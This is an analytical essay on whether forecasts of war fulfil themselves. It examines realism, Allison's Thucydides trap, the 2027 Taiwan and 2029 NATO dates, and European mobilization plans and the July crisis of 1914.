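Wendt mainly criticized realism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* describes as stressing competition and conflict between states. Realists advise governments to look after their own security because nobody else will. Wendt replied that governments create much of the danger by following this advice, which makes realism a self-fulfilling prophecy. An official who has learned that all states seek power will see a rival's new missiles as confirmation, and the official's response will lead the rival to the same conclusion.

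In *The Role Of Self-Fulfilling And Self-Negating Prophecies In International Relations*, Houghton (2009) argued that two more hopeful theories, the democratic peace (democracies do not fight each other) and the commercial peace (trade prevents war), are self-fulfilling rather than simply true or false for all time. This could work because two democratic governments that believe democracies never fight each other won't worry much about each other's armies. But most of the wars and peaceful years in the statistics on democracies came before the theory was well known, so the theory can't have caused them, although earlier leaders may have believed something similar.

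Houghton's third example is Samuel Huntington's forecast of a "clash of civilizations". Houghton considered it self-negating at the time, meaning that reactions to the forecast made it less likely to come true. Iran's president, Mohammad Khatami, for example, responded by proposing a "dialogue among civilizations", and the United Nations gave that name to the year 2001. Houghton thought the forecast could still become self-fulfilling.

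A theory can have these effects only if it reaches people in power and changes what they do. There is little evidence that realism has done this. In the undergraduate thesis *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Licata (2025) finds that American policymakers followed realist prescriptions from 1776 to 2025. But realism did not become an academic school until the twentieth century, so nobody can have taught it to the officials of 1776. They may instead have been responding to the dangers they faced, as realists would expect.

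The American government invaded Iraq in 2003 against the advice of most realists. Jervis notes in *Theories of International Relations* that they strongly opposed the invasion, arguing that the United States could protect itself even from an Iraq with nuclear weapons. *The Past as Prologue* later urged strategists and policymakers to re-examine realism "lest it be rejected out of hand", which suggests that realism did not already govern American policy.

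### From prediction to policy

A specific prediction that two countries will fight by a certain year may have more influence than a general theory. It could make war more likely in several ways:

- Commanders ask for money, move forces and write war plans to meet the date. The rival sees the forces and may not believe the explanation.
- People who favour compromise lose influence, because an agreement seems pointless if war is coming anyway.
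- The rival learns when its opponents expect to be ready, and may decide to act before then.
- Restraint starts to look naive, since anyone who proposes it has to explain why the experts are wrong.

When a prediction of war is public, both sides hear it and each knows that the other has heard it, so their reactions can reinforce each other. But one side's preparations for war could also deter the other from attacking.

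### The Thucydides trap

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison popularised the term "Thucydides trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. In *Destined for War* (2017) he listed 16 such rivalries since the late fifteenth century and found that 12 had ended in war. The exceptions were Portugal and Spain, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth century, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990. Allison meant the book as a warning and did not think that war between the United States and China was inevitable.

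Critics have disputed the list itself. It includes the war between Japan and the United States, although Japan's economy in 1941 was far smaller than America's and not about to overtake it. Joseph Nye, also of Harvard, objected that it is unclear what counts as a case. Britain, for example, allowed Prussia to create a powerful German empire in the nineteenth century and fought it in 1914, which could count as one case or two.

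With so few cases, such choices matter. If a critic removed three of the wars and added three peaceful transitions, the share ending in war would fall from 75 to 56 per cent. Even if every case were classified correctly and the 16 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48 to 93 per cent. The list also lacks a comparison group. To judge whether changes in power are dangerous, we would need to know how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other.

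The list is even weaker as evidence about predictions, because it does not record whether leaders expected war. A rising power could frighten its rival into war even if no scholar had described the pattern. Allison's phrase did reach people in power. In a 2015 speech in Seattle, Xi Jinping said there was no "Thucydides Trap", but that major countries might create one for themselves by repeatedly misjudging each other. This is close to Merton's argument, though a speech is poor evidence of what the Chinese or American government planned.

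### Taiwan and 2027

On 9 March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Pacific, told a Senate committee that he worried about China's ambitions, including Taiwan, and said that "the threat is manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years". People soon called the period up to 2027 the "Davidson window". Altman (2026) recounts in *'Davidson Window' Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong On China's Ability* that CIA director William Burns said two years later that Xi had told his army to be ready to invade by 2027. Such an order would not mean that Xi had decided to attack, and China has never publicly confirmed that he gave one.

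The date became a benchmark for American defence budgets and strategy in the Pacific, according to 吳's *戴維森窗口？* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. The American army began rotating troops, equipment and supplies through the islands nearest China. General Ronald Clark, who commands the army in the Pacific, said in October 2026 that his forces were still working towards 2027. Clark, who had helped prepare Davidson's testimony, called the date a deadline for preparedness and not a forecast of war, according to ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

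Davidson points to other changes since 2021. The United States has sent missiles to the Philippines, Japan has raised its defence spending from 1 to 2 per cent of GDP, and Taiwan has lengthened conscription. It is hard to say how much of this his warning caused, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's military exercises alarmed the same governments.

By late 2026, American officials thought it increasingly unlikely that China would invade Taiwan before 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Their main reasons were that an anti-corruption campaign had set back the Chinese military and that Chinese leaders wanted to see who won Taiwan's 2028 election. If the governing party won again, one official said, "I think 2028 becomes pretty sporty". The predicted danger had moved from 2027 to 2028 and now depended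 on the election.

So far, the case gives little support to the idea that the prediction is fulfilling itself. The Communist Party had announced a military goal for 2027, the army's centenary, a little over four months before Davidson testified, so China did not get the date from him. People who want to bargain also still speak up despite the prediction. President Trump has held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, calling it a "negotiating chip". But the danger has not passed. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) reports that Admiral Sam Paparo, who now holds Davidson's old command, said in December 2026 that he had always avoided treating 2027 as a "go by date", but that China's confidence was growing.

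### NATO and 2029

The European date, 2029, also began as a deadline for readiness. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, told parliament in June 2024 that the country had to be fit for war by then. *Tysk topgeneral advarer* (Panduro, 2026) reports that two years later the head of the German army, General Christian Freuding, said Germany and NATO should prepare for a Russian attack in 2029 or earlier. Many people similarly came to read Davidson's remark as giving the date of an invasion.

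In 2025 Germany exempted most defence spending from its constitutional limit on borrowing and planned to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on defence by 2029. Other European countries are rearming too. Warnings of war helped to justify this spending, but the war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection might have led to similar policies without them.

Rearming by a known date could create a dangerous period. Net.hr's *Njemački general podigao alarm* (2026) reports that officials consider the threat greatest in the next one to three years, because Europe is still building up its forces. If Russian leaders agree, they have a preventive motive to act before Europe is ready. Suppose they think that waiting until 2029 would lower their chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Under Powell's condition for preventive war, they would then have reason enough to fight now if war destroyed less than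 a sixth of what was at stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so the argument applies only if they expect a small war not to escalate.

Russian leaders know about the date. *Putin* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that Vladimir Putin denied on 1 October that he intends to attack anyone in 2029, 2030 or 2050. Four weeks later he said that Russia was ready for war with Europe but did not want it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Putin says Russia is ready for war with Europe* (2026). Neither statement reveals much about his intentions, because he sounded similar shortly before the full invasion of Ukraine, as ntv's *Putin beschwichtigt* (2026) points out.

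Some Europeans think the warnings are the real danger. *Russlands Bedrohung* (2026), published on the German commentary site NachDenkSeiten, suggests that politicians, think tanks and the army are setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy. Michael Rühle, a former head of political planning at NATO, also doubts the forecasts of an attack on the Baltic states, according to ИноСМИ's *Торговля страхом* (2026), a Russian translation of an article in *Die Welt*. Even if he is right, a wrong forecast does not necessarily make war more likely.

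### What would count as evidence

Military power may explain both the predictions and any war that follows. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) describes how China has adapted civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles and developed equipment for landing forces without a port. These ferries would make an invasion easier whether or not any admiral had mentioned 2027, and they also give admirals good reason to worry.

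Suppose power is shifting quickly in 50 of 100 rivalries. Experts predict war in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50. Whatever the experts predict, half of the rivalries with a quick shift in power end in war, as do a tenth of the rest. War then follows 21 of the 50 predictions but breaks out in only 9 of the 50 rivalries without one. The predictions seem to more than double the risk of war, although they have no effect on it. A fair test would compare rivalries with similar shifts in power, among which war in this example is equally common with and without a prediction.

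A warning that names a date may also help prevent the war it predicts. Davidson, who is now on the board of a defence contractor, said in November 2026 that he hoped to be wrong, because that would mean the measures he had recommended had worked. The measures could have that effect, but the officials who now doubt an invasion before 2028 mainly cite Chinese purges and a Taiwanese election. His reasoning also makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, because he could credit the measures if no war occurred.

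Peace is very weak evidence about whether allied action reduced the risk of war. Suppose one analyst thinks the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 was 50 per cent before the allies acted and 10 per cent afterwards, while another thinks it was always 5 per cent. The first therefore puts the chance of peace at 90 per cent and the second at 95 per cent, so a peaceful 2027 would do almost nothing to settle their argument. People who blame the warnings have the same problem, because they would say the forecast had caused a war if one came and could say governments had wisely ignored the forecast if none did.

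Records of how leaders made their decisions would be more useful evidence than whether war breaks out. If the forecasts are self-fulfilling, Chinese or Russian documents should show leaders bringing their plans forward because of the forecasts or the forces deployed in response to them. If the forecasts deter, the documents should show leaders postponing an attack for the same reasons. If they do neither, the documents should show that they didn't affect the timing of leaders' plans. Historians could also look for predictions that spread for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a misquoted remark or a round-numbered anniversary, and check whether the rival then changed its behaviour. Most of these documents will stay secret for decades, but analysts could already write down what they expect each side to do before 2027 and 2029, and what would change their minds.

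## Offensive plans and mobilization timetables before 1914

Historians have many records of what planners expected and decided before the First World War. Europe's general staffs, the officers who prepared for war, wrote down whom they expected to fight, who would attack first and how many days each army would need to mobilize. They based their railway timetables on these forecasts. All the major continental powers planned to begin a war by attacking.

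### How an army mobilized

In peacetime a continental power kept only part of its army in uniform. Most men served for two or three years and then went home as reservists, and the government could recall them. Austria-Hungary had about 415,000 soldiers in 1914 and called up another 1.5 million. As Rauchensteiner recounts in *The First World War*, a reservist reported with a yellow call-up card, passed a medical examination, joined a unit and collected his uniform and weapon before drill began. An infantry regiment might take in 10,000 extra men and hold back about half of them as replacements.

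Trains then carried the units to concentration areas near the frontier, where the armies assembled. The National Archives in London says each unit had to be ready at a given hour for a particular train, with no room to improvise. The model was Prussia's war against France in 1870. According to HistoryNet, the Prussians moved nearly half a million men to their concentration areas in 11 days.

By 1914 the expected times were close together:

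| Country | Days | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12 | Mobilization against Russia |
| Russia | 13–15 | The Russian staff's 1913 estimate. Troops from the Caucasus and Central Asia needed 40 days |
| Austria-Hungary | 16 | Mobilization against Russia. Rauchensteiner gives 15 to 18 days for large units, including rail transport |
| France | 17 | The actual time in August 1914, including transport to the frontier |

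The French figure comes from *1914 French mobilization* and the others from Sergeev's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014). The figures do not all measure the same thing, so the French were not necessarily five days behind the Germans. HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe* puts the gap at two or three days at best, because French recruits had further to travel to their depots. The most important change was in Russia. In 1906 German intelligence thought the Russian army would need 30 days.

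To see why a few days mattered, suppose two rivals each send 2 million men to the frontier over 16 days, or 125,000 a day. One starts three days early. On its eighth day it has 1 million men at the frontier to its rival's 625,000, an advantage of 1.6 to 1. On its sixteenth day the advantage is only 1.2 to 1, and three days later it is gone. A head start is therefore useful mainly to a side that can attack while it lasts and keep what it wins.

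Many officers before 1914 thought their country could gain an advantage by mobilizing before its rivals. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government in 1914 that each day's delay in calling up reservists would mean giving up ten to twelve miles of territory. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) estimates that a government could gain two to four days by mobilizing in secret, because its rivals usually noticed within 18 hours but then took a day or two to respond. The Russians had reason to fear a longer delay, because Austria-Hungary had mobilized on their border in 1912 without Russian intelligence detecting it.

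### The German plan

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and did not have enough troops to attack both. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) collects research on how the German general staff tried to solve this problem. In one chapter, Annika Mombauer describes the plan Germany used in 1914, which was devised by Helmuth von Moltke the younger, chief of the general staff from 1906. Moltke thought a few great battles could defeat France, which had no large reserves of men, whereas Russia could retreat into its interior and prolong the war indefinitely. He therefore planned to send most of the army against France and leave a small force to guard the east. Until 1913 the staff also kept an alternative plan for a main attack on Russia. It then dropped this plan, so even a quarrel that began with Russia would lead to an attack on France.

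Because the French had fortified their border with Germany, the German right wing would go round the forts through neutral Belgium. Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, had intended to cross the southern Netherlands as well. Moltke wanted the Netherlands to stay neutral as a "windpipe", so that Germany could trade through Dutch ports during a blockade. Avoiding Dutch territory meant that some 600,000 men would have to squeeze through a narrow gap between the German city of Aachen and the Dutch border.

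The Belgian fortress of Liège lay just beyond the gap and controlled a vital railway junction. Moltke's preparations for a long war made its opening days much more hurried, because he decided to seize Liège at once, before the Belgians could fortify the ground between its forts or blow up the bridges and tunnels.

### French and Russian plans

France's Plan XVII mainly specified where the armies would assemble. Joffre later said that he had no preconceived idea beyond a determination to attack with all his forces, and in August 1914 his armies advanced into Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken in 1871. Stefan Schmidt, writing in the volume by Ehlert and colleagues, finds that French leaders believed only an all-out offensive could bring victory, and only with Russian help. Plan XVII therefore depended on a forecast that Russia would attack Germany in time.

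In a military convention of 1892, Russia had promised to fight if Germany attacked France, and France had promised to fight if Germany attacked Russia or supported an Austrian attack on it. If the alliance led by Germany and Austria-Hungary began to mobilize, France and Russia would mobilize too, with France providing 1.3 million men and Russia at least 700,000 to 800,000.

Russia's 1910 plan was to assemble its armies deep inside the country and wait. Sergeev describes how the generals replaced it in 1912 with a plan to attack both Germany and Austria-Hungary before mobilization was complete. If Germany turned west first, four Russian armies would face Austria-Hungary and two would face Germany. If Germany turned east, which the generals thought less likely, one of the four would move to the German front. One of the generals, Yuri Danilov, expected the march on Paris to occupy the main German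 forces for about 60 days.

These forecasts reinforced one another. German planners intended to attack France first because they expected Russia to mobilize slowly. Joffre and the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, correctly guessed this in 1912 and concluded that they should advance on Germany from both sides at once. But the faster Russia could mobilize, the less time Moltke would have to defeat France, which gave him more reason to hurry.

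Moltke also assumed that France would join any war between Germany and Russia. When the German Foreign Office suggested that France might stay neutral, he replied that Germany would have to declare war on France immediately if its attitude was in doubt. Given the 1892 convention, Moltke was probably right that France would join, but under his plan Germany would not wait to see what France did.

### Why German mobilization meant invasion

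An army that has mobilized can usually wait before attacking. Russian troops could have stayed in their concentration areas while diplomats kept talking, though probably not for long, since France and Russia had agreed to attack Germany on the fifteenth day of mobilization. Jan Kusber, also in the volume by Ehlert and colleagues, argues that Russia mobilized partly because it expected Germany to mobilize faster, and that mobilization did not have to lead to an attack.

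Germany's plan left no pause between mobilization and invasion. Special units would enter Belgium and Luxembourg as soon as the order went out, and German troops did enter Luxembourg on the day Germany ordered full mobilization. Van Evera argues that Germany hurried because its planners thought they would lose their chance of victory if their more numerous enemies had time to assemble. He adds that they had to surprise Liège, because its garrison would strengthen its defences once Belgium mobilized in response.

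German planners kept the plan to attack Liège so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know of it. He therefore could not judge how little time a mobilization order would leave for negotiation.

*The Marne, 1914* (Herwig, 2020) argues that civilian leaders weighed their options and decided on war themselves, and that no government referred even in passing to a military timetable that required war. The last claim seems too strong, because Bethmann Hollweg said that if Russia mobilized, Germany could hardly go on talking and would have to strike immediately to have any chance of winning.

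### The cult of the offensive

The political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder argued in 1984 that the plans rested on a mistake about warfare. *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (Snyder 1984) argues that the military technology of 1914 gave defenders a large advantage, which should have made Europe very stable. Instead the powers adopted offensive doctrines, and each feared invasion. Van Evera called this faith in attack a cult, a word Joffre had used in his memoirs.

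The Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had recently shown how much rapid-firing rifles, machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders. Many officers explained this evidence away. The French general Ferdinand Foch imagined 2,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders who each fire one shot a minute, so the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute. With guns that fire ten times as fast, the difference grows to 10,000, and Foch concluded that better firearms favour the attack.

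Foch left out that attackers have to cross open ground while defenders can take cover. Suppose that one bullet in 100 hits a man in the open, one in 1,000 hits a man in a trench, and the attackers need five minutes to cross. With the slow guns, the attackers lose about 50 men and the defenders about 10. With the fast guns, those losses rise to about 480 and about 90. The attackers' extra bullets do not make up for their exposure.

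Other officers made subtler arguments. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a widely read German writer on war, accepted that defence was stronger on the battlefield but thought attack was far superior in conducting a war as a whole. British and French officers hoped that the high morale of attacking troops would overcome the defenders' firepower.

Van Evera derives five dangers from the belief that attack is easy:

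- Expansion seems cheaper, and also more necessary, because a state needs more territory and allies to feel safe.
- Mobilizing or striking first brings a larger advantage.
- Small changes in relative strength open "windows", periods in which a state must act before it becomes too weak.
- Governments take more risks in diplomacy, for example by acting first and leaving their rivals to accept the result.
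- Governments keep more secrets, so their rivals find it harder to see what will provoke them.

The evidence that leaders saw a closing window for war is the most persuasive. Russia was planning to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years. According to the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke said in May 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he did not know how Germany could then cope, and he proposed a policy aimed at provoking a war soon. Yet German leaders had helped to create this danger, because Germany's own military expansion after 1912 had provoked the Russian and French build-ups.

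The case is weaker for expansion, because leaders who wanted territory for other reasons could also cite security. An earlier foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, privately admitted in 1910 that nobody else would start a war if Germany did not. Van Evera accepts that security was sometimes a pretext, but says that the security argument still persuaded the German public, which then pushed the government to act recklessly. On the advantage of moving first, he concludes only that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure".

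### Why the staffs favoured attack

If defence was so strong, it is puzzling that professional soldiers in several countries planned to attack. Snyder argues in *Ideology of the Offensive* that military organizations have biases that lead them to prefer offensive plans even when their country's aim is self-defence. He explains each country separately, and argues that in France the army was partly defending itself as an institution. Officers believed that an offensive needed long-serving regulars, so an offensive doctrine helped them resist politicians who wanted to rely more on reservists.

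The National Interest's *The Great War* argues that the planners fully understood the defensive power of the new weapons, but also believed that no economy could stand a long war. They therefore had to win quickly, which meant attacking. The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) similarly argues that Germany lacked the economic strength for a long war, especially if Britain joined its enemies.

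Whether better information could have prevented the war depends partly on why generals wanted to attack. It might have changed the mind of a general who underrated machine guns, but perhaps not of one who expected to lose a long war. Van Evera responds that Germany had a better option, which was to defend in the west and make a limited attack in the east, as Moltke's uncle had planned decades earlier. He thinks such a plan might well have confined the war to Eastern Europe.

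The two explanations can both be partly true. The title of one of Snyder's chapters on Germany, "The 'Necessary' Is Possible", suggests how they might fit together. Planners who could see only one way to win had a strong motive to believe it would work.

### Did German leaders expect a short war?

The political scientist Keir Lieber made the most direct attack on the thesis in *The New History of World War I* (2007). Drawing on newly available evidence, he argued that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open". In his account, they wanted to dominate Europe and knew that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. He argued that they did not misjudge modern weapons or attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, 1914 is a poor example of a war caused by fear, and theories built on it, including the spiral model, lose their best-known case.

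1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* says that Schlieffen expected to defeat France within weeks, but that German officers disagreed about whether a short war was possible and that Moltke ultimately expected a long one. Moltke's concern for Dutch ports fits that expectation well, since a blockade would do little harm in a war of a few weeks.

But a general can expect a long war and still believe that its first weeks will be decisive. Moltke wrote in 1911 that Germany must end the war "at least on one side as quickly as possible". In the summer of 1914 the Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that the general staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. Most of the dangers Van Evera describes follow from this belief about the first weeks. If Moltke thought he could defeat France only by moving at once, he had reason to rush to Liège, however long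 he expected the fighting against Russia and Britain to last.

Lieber's claim about German aims is harder for Van Evera and Snyder to answer. If German leaders would have gone to war to dominate Europe even when they felt safe, correcting their view of attack and defence might only have made them more cautious about when to start. Snyder replied in a 2008 exchange, *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*. He and Lieber disagreed about whether the new evidence is consistent with defensive realism, the school of thought that relies on the security dilemma and the offence-defence balance.

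### Was there a Schlieffen Plan?

Lieber also denied that Germany had a bold plan for a quick victory, a question military historians have debated separately. In the traditional view, Schlieffen left such a plan in a memorandum of 1905–06. A huge right wing would sweep through Belgium and the Netherlands, go around Paris and destroy the French army. After the war, former staff officers claimed that Germany would have won with this plan if Moltke had not weakened it.

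In *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, the historian and former American army officer Terence Zuber argued that Schlieffen's memorandum was never Germany's war plan, and that the German officers had made a legend of it to excuse their failure. He pointed out that Schlieffen did not have enough troops to carry it out. Schlieffen's daughters also kept the document in an ordinary drawer, which would be a strange place for a top-secret plan. Zuber also argued that Schlieffen preferred to counterattack after an enemy advance, and that Germany was not the aggressor in the west.

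The dispute has lasted partly because an Allied bombing raid destroyed the German army's archive in 1945. But Gerhard Gross, who co-edited *The Schlieffen Plan*, found surviving copies of deployment orders and other papers that show Schlieffen repeatedly studied how to encircle the French army on French soil. Gross sees the memorandum as guidance for Schlieffen's successor, and grants that it was not a detailed plan of operations.

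Some evidence also predates the post-war excuses. On 10 September 1914 the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, wrote in his diary that "Schlieffen's notes have come to an end", and that Moltke's wits had ended with them. Falkenhayn evidently thought Moltke had been following Schlieffen's ideas.

Zuber seems to be right that no infallible plan for victory existed, but wrong about Germany's intentions in the west. In December 1912 Moltke told the chancellor that Germany would have to violate Belgian neutrality to take the offensive against France, and he did not present this as a reply to a French advance. Mombauer therefore prefers to speak of a "Moltke Plan", which kept Schlieffen's main idea and changed much of the rest. The cult of the offensive thesis requires only a plan that made an early attack seem essential, which Germany had in 1914, so the thesis does not depend on Schlieffen's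 memorandum.

Zuber also stresses the Franco-Russian agreement to attack on the fifteenth day. Mombauer calls this irrelevant because Germany invaded its western neighbours long before then. She is right about who attacked first, but the agreement is relevant to whether German fears were false. It shows that German planners correctly expected attacks from both sides once a war had begun, but not that France or Russia would have begun one.

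## The July crisis of 1914 and the dispute over its cause

Europe's general staffs had war plans ready for years before they used them in 1914. The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. On 5 and 6 July Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary in whatever it did about Serbia, a promise historians call the "blank cheque". On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of harsh demands. By 4 August five great powers were at war: Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain.

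### From the ultimatum to general war

The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, did not know about the German promise, and the ultimatum took him by surprise. The historian Stephen Schuker describes his reaction in *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate about the war's origins. Sazonov told Tsar Nicholas II that Vienna and Berlin would not have written such a document unless they wanted a general European war. The tsar found this hard to believe. On 24 July Sazonov argued in cabinet that if Russia backed down again, as it had twice in five years, others would see it as a declining power and challenge it further.

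On 25 July Russian leaders approved secret preparations that would help the army mobilize faster. They also agreed in principle to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, mainly as a signal. Their officers failed to tell them that this partial mobilization would hinder a full one. Serbia sent an evasive reply to the ultimatum the same day.

Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, learned of the Russian preparations on 26 July but kept encouraging Austria-Hungary. He and his colleagues thought Russia was probably bluffing. A Bavarian diplomat had reported on 18 July that Arthur Zimmermann, a senior Foreign Office official, was counting on Russia to be bluffing. Yet earlier in the month Zimmermann had apparently put the chance of a wider war at 90 per cent.

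Sazonov sounded more conciliatory on 27 July, when he told the German ambassador that the powers should build "a golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary. But he also told his own ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any French pressure for moderation. He may have wanted a settlement, or only more time for the army.

On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's reply and decided there was no longer any reason for war. His view did not reach Vienna before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia that day. Meanwhile, Moltke warned Bethmann that Germany's military position was getting worse daily as its likely enemies prepared for war. Moltke had good reports of these preparations. In 1976 the historian Ulrich Trumpener showed that the German army knew more about the Russian preparations than the published diplomatic documents had suggested.

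Each side's fears most clearly increased the other's on 29 July. Russia announced its partial mobilization, and Sazonov assured the German ambassador that a mobilized Russian army could wait behind its frontier for weeks. Bethmann warned that further Russian measures would force Germany to mobilize. He meant to stop the preparations, but Sazonov concluded that war was now probably unavoidable and pressed for full mobilization. The tsar agreed, but withdrew the order that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, overruling his chief of staff's objection that nobody could stop a mobilization.

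At three the next morning Bethmann told Austria-Hungary to accept a negotiated settlement, because Germany would not let Vienna drag it into a world war. He had just heard about Russia's partial mobilization and that Britain would probably fight, so it is hard to tell which report changed his mind. Early that afternoon Moltke persuaded him to drop the effort. A few hours later Sazonov convinced the tsar that Germany had already chosen war irreversibly, and Nicholas ordered general mobilization.

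The news reached Berlin on the morning of 31 July. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilizing and demanded to know whether France would stay neutral. Grey offered that day to abandon France and Russia if they refused a reasonable German proposal, but the offer came too late. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. It invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain entered the war.

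### War through fear and timetables

In one reading, these leaders lost control. *Russian War Guilt*, in the Claremont Review of Books, summarizes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's argument that railway timetables left politicians unable to control the decision. Van Evera put more weight on the belief that attackers had the advantage, which made every delay look dangerous. The events of 29 and 30 July are the best evidence for this reading. Sazonov took a German warning as proof of hostile intent, while Moltke saw Russian precautions as a reason to hurry. The French commander, Joffre, had false intelligence that Germany could mobilize in secret.

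The tsar and the Kaiser both found they could stop their armies. The tsar did so on 29 July. On 1 August the Kaiser heard that Britain would keep France neutral and ordered a halt in the west. Moltke was distraught but had to comply until the report turned out to be false. Austria-Hungary and Russia had also kept mobilized troops on their common border from December 1912 to March 1913 without going to war.

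Germany also behaved oddly for a state that feared being struck first. In his lecture notes *Origins of World War I, Part II*, Van Evera observes that Russia and France took the first major military steps while German leaders seemed in no hurry to seize the initiative. Bethmann wanted Russia to mobilize first, so that Germans would believe they were defending themselves.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg made the most thorough case against the idea that leaders lost control, first in a 1991 essay and again in the 2017 debate. He argues that civilian leaders chose each step knowing roughly where it led. In his account, Bethmann understood that, given Germany's war plan, a Russian general mobilization would lead more or less automatically to a German attack. Russian leaders also knew that their early measures were risky, he reasons, because otherwise they would not have tried to hide them.

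Both published replies accept that timetables did not force leaders to act as they did. Schuker is less sure that the Russians were choosing war, because their mobilized army could have stood still. In any case, Trachtenberg's argument does not rule out that a leader knowingly ordered a step that meant war because he wrongly believed the other side had already decided to fight. On 30 July, Sazonov urged the tsar to mobilize because he thought Germany had already chosen war. The tsar still controlled his army, but this does not show whether he was right about Germany.

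Trachtenberg also points out that military preparations made war more likely but gave governments a reason to negotiate, since neither Bethmann nor Grey worked hard for a settlement until war seemed close. A government that sees its rival arming may compromise, or may conclude that its rival is so hostile that it is better to fight now. Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann was drawn to both responses on the night of 29 July. Since Russian preparations had helped to start the peace process, it would be misleading to blame Russia's mobilization for ending it.

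### Did Germany choose the war?

Sazonov's belief was correct if Germany had already decided on war. In two books published in 1961 and 1969, the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that it had. He held that German leaders used the Sarajevo murders to start a war with France and Russia that they already wanted. His opponents in West Germany included leading historians and politicians, and in 1964 the government withdrew funding for his American lecture tour. In *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, Mulligan (2016) finds that political concerns shaped the debate from the start but have mattered less as the war has receded into the past.

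People who blame Germany for the war disagree about how far its aims went. Van Evera's notes distinguish five versions of this view by how German leaders would have ranked four outcomes. The outcomes included a compromise, in which Austria-Hungary would have made Serbia crush the Black Hand, a secret nationalist society, but left Serbia independent. They also included a continental war involving France and Russia, and a world war involving Britain as well.

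| How much the version blames Germany | German preferences, best outcome first |
|---|---|
| Least | Serbia destroyed without a wider war; compromise; continental war; world war |
| Medium-low | Serbia destroyed; continental war; compromise; world war |
| Medium | Continental war; Serbia destroyed; compromise; world war |
| Medium-high | Continental war; Serbia destroyed; world war; compromise |
| Most | Continental war; world war; Serbia destroyed; compromise |

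In the first version, Germany took a gamble that failed. Jarausch (1969) defends a view of this kind in *The Illusion of Limited War*, arguing that Bethmann took a "calculated risk" by backing a local war in the hope of splitting France and Britain from Russia. In the other four versions, German leaders preferred at least a continental war to the only compromise realistically available.

Fischer's most ambitious claim concerned a meeting on 8 December 1912. The Kaiser summoned his generals and admirals after Grey warned that Russia would fight if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. Moltke wanted war, "the sooner the better", but Admiral Tirpitz asked for eighteen months' delay. According to *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), the meeting postponed any general conflict until Germany had enlarged its army and widened the Kiel Canal for its biggest battleships, which it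 would do by the summer of 1914.

The timing is suggestive, but Bethmann was not at the meeting, and an admiral who attended noted that it had achieved almost nothing. Van Evera reports one possible reply, that the admiral was disappointed because he wanted war at once. Still, nearly all historians have given up the idea that the meeting set a date for war, and in 1988 Fischer denied ever having claimed it.

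Trachtenberg also found serious problems when he checked Fischer's sources. Fischer quoted Bethmann as saying on 30 July that Austria-Hungary had forced Russia to mobilize and that Russia did not want war. This seemed to show that Bethmann saw no need to respond with force. But Bethmann was talking about Russia's partial mobilization, since news of the general mobilization had not arrived. He was also repeating Sazonov's explanation, which he went on to dispute.

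Historians also dispute the meaning of a letter that Jagow, the German foreign secretary, sent to his ambassador in London on 18 July. Fischer read it as an argument for war before Russia became stronger. Trachtenberg thinks Jagow was instead arguing that Russia was unready and would stay out, so the war could remain local. Schuker thinks Fischer's reading was fair, because Jagow added that he did not want a preventive war but that Germany must not recoil if the opportunity arose. The letter best fits the view that Germany was gambling, since Jagow hoped for a local war and was prepared to accept a larger one.

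The political scientist Dale Copeland makes the strongest current case for deliberate choice in his reply in Jervis and colleagues. He relies on two puzzles. Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in 1912–13 but urged it on in July 1914, and it declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it expected to fight the Russian army in earnest. Copeland thinks Bethmann wanted to make sure that Russia and Austria-Hungary could not settle their quarrel at the last minute.

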